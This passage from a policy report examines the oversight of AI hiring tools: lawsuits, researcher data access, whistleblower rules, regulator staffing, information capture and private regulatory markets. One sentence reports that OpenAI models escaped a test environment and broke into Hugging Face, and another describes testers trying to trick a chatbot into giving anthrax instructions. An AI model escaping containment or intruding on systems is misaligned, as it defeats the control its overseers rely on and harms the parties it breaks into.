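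The public might still see only part of it. Courts often keep commercial data and applicants' files confidential, and the parties could settle before a trial. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She has not yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and Workday denies that they do.

### Kistler v. Eightfold

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, the vendor whose researchers compared impact ratios in 2025, in a California court on 20 January 2026. The case has since moved to federal court, and they do not need to prove discrimination. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) alleges that Eightfold secretly collects information about applicants, much of it sensitive and often inaccurate, and scores the applicants from 0 to 5.

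The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law best known for letting people see and correct their credit files, also covers reports that employers buy about job applicants. The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold's evaluations are such reports. Akin Gump (2026) lists social media profiles, location data and online activity among the information that Eightfold allegedly collected, and mentions labels such as "team player" and "introvert".

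If the Act applies, an employer must tell an applicant in a separate document that it will obtain a report, and get her written permission. The employer must also send her a copy before rejecting her because of the report, according to Fisher Phillips, another employment law firm. An applicant to the logistics company could then find out, in time to object, that a tool had confused her with someone else or missed her last job.

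The Act would reveal less about discrimination, because one report does not show how other people scored or how the company calculated the score. A worker group could collect reports from many applicants, but those who volunteered might not be typical.

In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports Eightfold's argument that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency. Whether the Act covers a tool may depend largely on where the tool's information comes from. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) describes the plaintiffs' claim that Eightfold gathers material from online sources, which resembles what a background-check company does. A tool that reads only the résumé an applicant submits bears less resemblance to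 such a company, so the logistics company's tool might fall outside the Act even if Kistler and Bhaumik win.

### The pymetrics data agreement

pymetrics gave researchers its hiring data without a court order. The researchers included their contract in the paper that found adverse impact in individual jobs. Its main terms were:

- The researchers could publish whatever they found. pymetrics had 30 days to review a draft and could require them to remove only its confidential information.
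- Confidential information meant material that pymetrics had supplied in writing and clearly marked as confidential, and that was not already available elsewhere.
- If a draft revealed something patentable, pymetrics could delay publication by up to another 30 days.
- If the findings were negative, pymetrics could begin fixing the problems and have the publication describe its efforts.
- The researchers could use the data only for the agreed project and could not pass it on. Access ended on 31 December 2025, and they had to delete the data within 24 hours.

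Bommasani and colleagues describe these terms as giving pymetrics no power to edit, restrict or veto the research. This is a fair description of the conclusions, though the company could still remove confidential details. Either side could also end the agreement with 30 days' notice, so a company worried about early results could have cut off access, though nothing in the paper suggests that pymetrics did.

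An earlier study, which pymetrics paid for, examined seven of the company's models and found that pymetrics constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. The independent researchers had records of real decisions. A model can pass a check during training and still produce unequal results with real applicants, so the different results do not prove that payment influenced the first group. They do show the value of letting researchers see how a tool performs once it is in use.

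The ban on sharing protects applicants but prevents other researchers from rerunning the analysis on the same records. A longer-lasting agreement might let a second team check the results in a secure facility before the data become unavailable.

The larger weakness is that pymetrics could have refused to share its data. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data or asking applicants about race. They want legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, and point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million EU users to share some data with researchers. That law covers LinkedIn but not a specialised hiring vendor. A similar law for hiring would need a different threshold, such as the number of applicants a vendor scores each year.

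### Testing without permission

Researchers who cannot get an agreement can still test a tool with invented applicants, as Privacy International did. Many websites forbid false profiles in their terms of use, and US researchers once feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics who planned to use fictitious profiles to test job sites for discrimination asked a federal court whether this would be a crime. The court ruled that breaking a website's terms of use was not enough to violate the Act.

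That ruling came from a trial court and does not bind other courts. It also leaves companies free to close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research, but the policy concerns security flaws, and a résumé-screening tool's bias against women may not count as one.

A fuller "safe harbour" would protect researchers from lawsuits and account bans if they followed set rules. For tests of hiring tools, the rules could require researchers to avoid real applicants' data, limit the number of false applications and withdraw any invented candidate before a recruiter spent time on an interview. A legislature could write this protection without deciding which trade secrets vendors must reveal, because researchers would see only the tool's outputs. For the same reason, the protection would not help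 them obtain records of real decisions.

### Employees who report problems

An employee may know about a problem that no outsider would think to test for. A whistleblower revealed how Facebook weighted angry reactions. SB 53 forbids covered developers to punish employees responsible for managing safety risks who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to outside evaluators such as METR. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

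These protections are poorly suited to hiring. SB 53 does not treat a biased screening tool as a catastrophic danger. California's general whistleblower law is broader and protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of any law. Title VII protects people who oppose discrimination, but it is less clear whether it protects a vendor's engineer who reports bias against another company's applicants.

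Even a well-protected employee can report only what she has seen. An engineer at the logistics company's vendor could reveal the instruction about steady career progression, but she could not know how many women had missed out on an interview because of it unless the logistics company had shared its records.

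## How regulators can obtain the expertise they lack

Suppose an employment regulator obtains the vendor's instruction about steady career progression and the logistics company's records, which show that women advanced at 0.8 times the men's rate. The regulator needs someone to rerun the résumés without the instruction, to find out whether it contributed to the gap, and someone to judge whether a warehouse supervisor needs an unbroken career. If it employs neither, it cannot use the documents.

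### The parts of regulatory capacity

Regulatory capacity is a regulator's practical ability to write, apply, enforce and revise rules. It has at least six parts, and each part is needed for a different task to succeed.

| Part | What it allows in the logistics company's case | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Rerunning the résumés with and without the instruction | The regulator receives test results and cannot tell whether the tests were sound |
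| Domain skill | Judging whether the job needs an unbroken career | The regulator finds a gap in scores and cannot say whether the job justifies it |
| Staff time | Checking employers that nobody has complained about | Enforcement depends on applicants who may not know that software screened them |
| Power to demand information | Getting records from both vendor and employer | The regulator sees what companies volunteer |
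| Independence | Publishing a finding that the vendor dislikes | The regulator softens the finding or drops it |
| Speed of revision | Applying the rule to the vendor's next model | The regulator enforces tests designed for tools that employers no longer use |

Regulators need expertise, legal powers and a readiness to use them, and more of one rarely makes up for a lack of another. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that it was unclear whether the EU's AI Act could be enforced over the breach, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Extra engineers could not have given the EU's AI Office a clearer legal power. The New York City department that enforces the city's hiring audit law had the opposite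 problem, because it had the power to investigate but rarely used it.

Lawmakers can speed up revision by deciding some responses in advance. Xavier suggests "if-then" triggers, which automatically impose stricter controls when a certain capability or pattern of incidents appears. For example, a hiring rule could require an employer to pause a tool if the impact ratio for any large group of applicants fell below a set level after a model update, so the regulator would not need a new rule for each model.

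### Staff and budgets

| Body | Size | Main expertise |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140 staff by mid-2026, over 40 of them in AI safety; budget of €46.5 million in figures from 2025 | General-purpose models, cybersecurity |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff; started with £100 million | Testing models for security risks |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Its predecessor started with $10 million in 2023 | Measuring and testing models |
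| US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | Roughly 2,000 staff and $455 million in 2024 | Employment discrimination |

The AI Office's staff numbers come from a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief. Virkkunen said most people in the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower count for the unit that evaluates models. Days later, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people.

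The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its staff now have to assess the replies. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) predicts that enforcement will depend mainly on complaints until the team grows.

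The UK's AI Security Institute has more technical staff than the AI Office's safety unit has staff in total. It will receive another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute tests models but does not regulate companies. Hadfield and Clark noted that, as of 2025, neither Britain nor the United States required developers to use its government's tests.

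The figures for the American bodies are older. The $10 million comes from Longterm Wiki's *EU AI Office*, which also covers related institutions. The EEOC's budget is much larger, but it comes to only about $5,100 for each of the about 88,500 new discrimination charges the agency received in fiscal year 2024, and it also pays for everything else the agency does.

The first three bodies have people who test models, while the EEOC has the hiring experts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four specialists at the UK institute trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. The same skills would help test a hiring tool, but that isn't the institute's job. Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* lists the institute's concerns as chemical and biological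 weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

### Information capture

A regulator that learns about a technology mainly from the companies it regulates may come to see the problem as they do. This is called information capture, and it can happen without bribes or job offers. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, describes two ways it can happen. Companies can overwhelm a regulator with complex material or show it only some of their evidence. For example, a company that sells hiring software might brief officials at length on how accurately the software reads résumés but never mention how it treats career breaks. The officials might then write a careful rule about reading accuracy that doesn't address career breaks.

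The best-known case of industry influence in AI policy is the expert group that wrote the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines. Only four of its 52 members were ethicists, and von Knebel quotes a participant who complained of "extreme industrial weight". The group dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens in favour of what industry representatives called a "positive vision". Companies influenced the document, but they may have done so by outnumbering their opponents rather than by changing how officials understood the issue. Their influence also had limits, since the AI Act later banned some uses of AI, including social scoring.

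Technical standards carry a similar risk. Hadfield and Clark point out that engineers write most standards at ISO, the international standards body, and that most of these engineers work for companies that will adopt the standards. ISO's 2021 report on bias in AI offers statistical measures. Hadfield and Clark object that deciding what counts as discrimination is a job for judges, juries and specialised regulators, who answer to the public. The standards can also be hard for outsiders to access. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 of them, under a licence that forbade sharing.

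Funding can also create dependence. The UK government is putting £100 million into a new AI biosecurity lab, and EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources. The lab is not a regulator. The companies' support may give it computing power it could not otherwise afford, but its researchers may hesitate to criticise companies that supply so much of what they use.

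These cases show the conditions for information capture more clearly than its effects. In New York, for example, industry won one dispute over the hiring law's definition and lost another. A researcher could measure capture by having a vendor brief one group of officials and independent experts brief another, then comparing the rules each group drafted.

### Hiring specialists at competitive pay

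An agency with its own specialists can check a company's claims without asking the company to explain them, but AI companies pay specialists much more. The UK institute showed that a government can still recruit quickly. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* reports that the institute took less than three months to hire people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies. By contrast, the EU AI Office had no head of its safety unit after more than 100 days.

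Money probably helped the UK institute recruit, since it started with more than twice the AI Office's budget. Public bodies also compete for the same staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that at least two of the office's staff had left for the UK institute that year.

Recruits also bring their former employers' assumptions. The UK institute's chief technology officer led a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They know what to ask developers, but they may share developers' views of which risks matter. The institute's interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and adds another perspective, but not one from the field of hiring.

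An employment regulator may not need expensive AI specialists on staff. Researchers have tested screening tools with little more than carefully written résumés and the ability to submit them. A statistician, a work psychologist and a competent programmer could run many of these tests. The regulator would need a specialist in model internals only for harder questions, such as whether a model has learned to infer an applicant's sex.

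### Secondments and expert panels

In a secondment, someone from a company, university or other organisation works for the regulator for a fixed period. Canada plans to bring 50 outside leaders into its public service this way. Singapore also sends civil servants to private companies. An employment regulator could borrow an engineer from a company that sells hiring software, but a university engineer would have less to gain from a lenient rule.

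The evidence on whether such moves corrupt regulators is mixed. Von Knebel cites research in which commissioners who later joined an industry became more favourable to it in their last year in office. Other studies found that companies often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, perhaps because toughness shows competence. A ban on taking industry jobs afterwards would reduce the temptation, but it could also discourage good candidates. The regulator also loses a secondee's knowledge when they leave, unless permanent staff have worked alongside them and can repeat the tests.

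Panels are cheaper and can cover more fields. The AI Act creates a Scientific Panel of independent experts and an Advisory Forum, which the European Commission describes as a balanced selection from industry, academia, think tanks and civil society. Such a panel could tell the AI Office that a measure of fairness makes no sense for seasonal warehouse work.

The EU AI Act's advisory forum may take a long time to give its advice. Applications to join closed in September 2025. The following April, civil society groups protested in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* that the forum still had not been set up. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it held its second meeting on 16 November 2026. Members chose one co-chair for commercial interests and one for non-commercial interests, which addresses part of the problem with the earlier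 expert group, but officials can still ignore the forum's advice.

von Knebel gives two examples of how to make outside advice fairer. Peru's communications and energy regulators publish a table of the comments they receive, with their reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. Canada's energy regulator pays non-profit groups and individuals to prepare evidence and attend hearings. Similar funding could have helped the labour organisations that were scarce among the commenters on New York's hiring rules.

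### A technical unit that regulators share

Several regulators can also share one team of testers. Suppose five regulators, for employment, health, finance, education and housing, each need 300 days of model testing a year, and one tester works 200 days. Each regulator alone could justify one and a half testers, but together they could employ seven or eight, enough to include a statistician, a security specialist and someone who can examine a model's weights. The team might also notice that the same model penalizes career breaks in job applications and income gaps in loan applications.

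The EU has a similar arrangement for cybersecurity, in which its specialist agency, ENISA, supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office. New York City's Office of Technology and Innovation could have provided similar support for the hiring law, but the department enforcing that law did not consult it. A shared unit therefore needs a rule about when regulators must consult it.

It also needs a rule about whose work comes first. If a security scare took 1,000 of the unit's 1,500 days, each regulator would have only 100 days left. Politicians are likely to care more about a cyberattack than about résumé scores, so the employment regulator should have a guaranteed minimum number of days. A unit that serves five fields will also know none of them well. Its testers could report that a tool gives lower scores to people without a forklift licence, but they would have to ask someone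 else whether the job requires one.

### Pairing model testers with domain experts

A mixed team puts the two kinds of expert on the same case from the start. For the logistics company, a work psychologist would first list a supervisor's duties, and an employment lawyer would choose which groups to compare. The tester would write matched résumés with and without a career break, then measure the difference in scores after the psychologist had checked that the résumés looked realistic. The psychologist would look for evidence that an unbroken career predicts good supervision, and the lawyer would decide whether that evidence met the legal standard.

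*Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, by Nay and Paredes in The Regulatory Review, proposes that agencies' lawyers work closely with AI engineers. In one example, the lawyers ask a model to interpret a regulation, and the engineers automate the questions so that the agency can measure how often the model answers correctly. Nay founded an AI company, Norm Ai, and Paredes works there. They are mainly interested in rules that make AI easier to adopt, but their case for collaboration also applies to stricter rules, because neither lawyers nor engineers can design a good test alone.

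At MultiCo, recruiters and data specialists corrected each other's mistakes, which also supports using mixed teams. But the two groups needed months of contact and still disagreed about which assessment to trust. A small regulator could not do this for every tool, but it could use a mixed team to design a standard test for a common job, then let less specialised staff run it. Domain experts also need to be able to overrule the testers on questions about the job, or people may trust a precise score more than they should.

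### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can build enough of this expertise themselves. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn aims such as "no discrimination" into technical requirements, which Hadfield and Clark call a technical deficit. Governments often respond by leaving the details to industry standards bodies, but this creates a democratic deficit, because people whom voters cannot remove then make choices about values. Under an ISO standard on managing AI, for example, a company sets objectives such as fairness and decides what they mean.

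Under their proposed solution, regulatory markets, the government decides what result it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Each regulated company must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which can be businesses or non-profits. With the government's authorisation, the regulators can impose requirements and collect fines.

Hadfield and Clark mention that a government might prohibit hiring practices with an unjustifiable disparate impact. Suppose a state does so and licenses three private regulators. One collects every employer's selection rates each month. Another runs test résumés whenever a vendor changes its model, and the third asks panels of experienced supervisors to review rejected applications. The logistics company can choose any of the three and switch later. The regulators compete on price and convenience, but not on how well they protect applicants, since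 all three must achieve the result the state requires to keep their licences.

The state would audit each private regulator's results. It might take a random sample of hiring decisions from the regulator's customers and compare selection rates for each job. If the results were poor, it could attach conditions to the regulator's licence, or suspend or revoke it.

Hadfield and Clark expect competition among private regulators to attract investment in better methods of oversight, such as software that monitors a system continuously. They think governments are poorly suited to invent such tools, even if they can recruit good engineers. Private regulators could also work in several countries. In one of their examples, seven private regulators oversee facial recognition, some by auditing training data, some by testing outputs and one through jury-like panels. Each country licenses only the regulators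 whose methods it trusts. A company can then satisfy several governments through one regulator, while each government keeps its own goals.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary alternative in which developers that meet a private certifier's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The government would authorise and oversee the certifiers. Ball is mainly concerned with serious physical harm and loss of property, but he would allow policymakers to add algorithmic bias if they also protected certified companies from liability under civil rights law. An applicant rejected by an AI system might then lose her discrimination claim because a certifier had approved the system.

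### Whether companies would choose lenient overseers

Companies that choose and pay their own private regulators have a reason to pick the most lenient one, so a strict regulator could lose customers.

The threat of losing a licence works only if it is likely enough. Suppose leniency would bring a private regulator an extra $2 million a year, and its licence is worth $20 million. If p is the yearly chance that leniency costs it the licence, leniency pays whenever:

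p × $20 million < $2 million

The government would therefore have to catch and punish leniency more than 10% of the time each year. It would also need enough other private regulators to take over the customers, or the threat would not be believable.

Hadfield and Clark accept that this is a serious risk. Besides audits and penalties, they suggest limiting market share, using competition law to prevent collusion, and making it easy for companies to switch regulators. They also expect private regulators to report rivals that cheat. But easy switching also helps companies leave a strict regulator, and private regulators may not report each other if they all profit from leniency.

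They cite two failures of private oversight as warnings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government supervision and were shielded from liability for their errors. Before the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft, while government inspectors repeatedly warned that oversight was inadequate. New York's hiring law, under which employers chose and paid their auditors, is only a partial warning because it did not license auditors or require a particular result.

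An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a stronger safeguard. Factories there had chosen and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. In the experiment, which Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013, auditors were instead assigned at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and randomly rechecked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. A government could assign private regulators in the same way, though it would give up much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark's proposal relies on. It would also be harder to recheck a claim that a hiring tool is fair than a pollution reading.

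Hadfield and Clark's proposal would reduce the government's need to recruit experts but not eliminate it because, as they acknowledge, officials must be able to evaluate private regulators. The proposal would help more when the government can count the results it wants. Selection rates are easy to count, but judging whether a disparity is justified also takes a work psychologist and a lawyer.

Results are much harder to count for rare disasters. In Hadfield and Clark's example about biological weapons, a government cannot wait for attacks to find out whether private testers are doing their job. A panel of experts would decide whether each tester's methods justify "high confidence" that a model is safe. Making that judgment requires much of the technical knowledge the government lacks.

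The saving in staff time is clearer, since in Hadfield and Clark's hypothetical a government would oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Those regulators would charge companies for their services, so less of the cost would fall on public budgets. But if the government cut its own auditing team because private regulators were doing the work, it would remove the main check on those regulators.

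### Sector agencies or a central AI body

The staff of an agency that regulates employment know the law, the industry and the excuses employers tend to give. The agency may already have powers over employers. Nay and Paredes want to add engineers to such agencies because the existing staff's knowledge of the field is hard to replace. These agencies can also check how an employer has set up an AI tool, which a general test of the model would miss.

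A central body can concentrate scarce testers and deal directly with the few companies that train leading models. If one model has the same flaw in hiring, lending and housing, a central body needs to investigate it only once. The EU has moved in this direction. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the AI Office planned to hire 53 people, partly to centralise enforcement. Ball opposes a single government regulator on practical and political grounds, and wants several private bodies to try different approaches.

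Central bodies also tend to concentrate on the risks that governments fear most. The UK institute's focus on security is reasonable, but it leaves the risks of AI in hiring to others. Its need for access to models can also affect its priorities. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. A body that needs developers' cooperation has a reason to avoid antagonising them, especially if the law does not oblige them to let it test their models.

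For hiring, the case is stronger for a sector agency to lead, with support from a central body. The agency could set the standard for each kind of job and investigate employers, while the central body could test the underlying model and demand documents from its developer. Each would need the right to ask the other for help and receive a reply by a deadline. Even teams within one institution can struggle to coordinate. Uuk describes policy researcher Lena-Maria Böswald's proposal that the AI Office and the Commission's online platform team connect their separate risk assessments of ChatGPT.

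Expertise in the right agency also does little if its leaders do not want to use it. The EEOC has the hiring knowledge that the AI testing bodies lack, but in 2025 it told staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact. If the US testing centre found that a popular model marked down women with career breaks, the EEOC might understand the finding and still not act on it.
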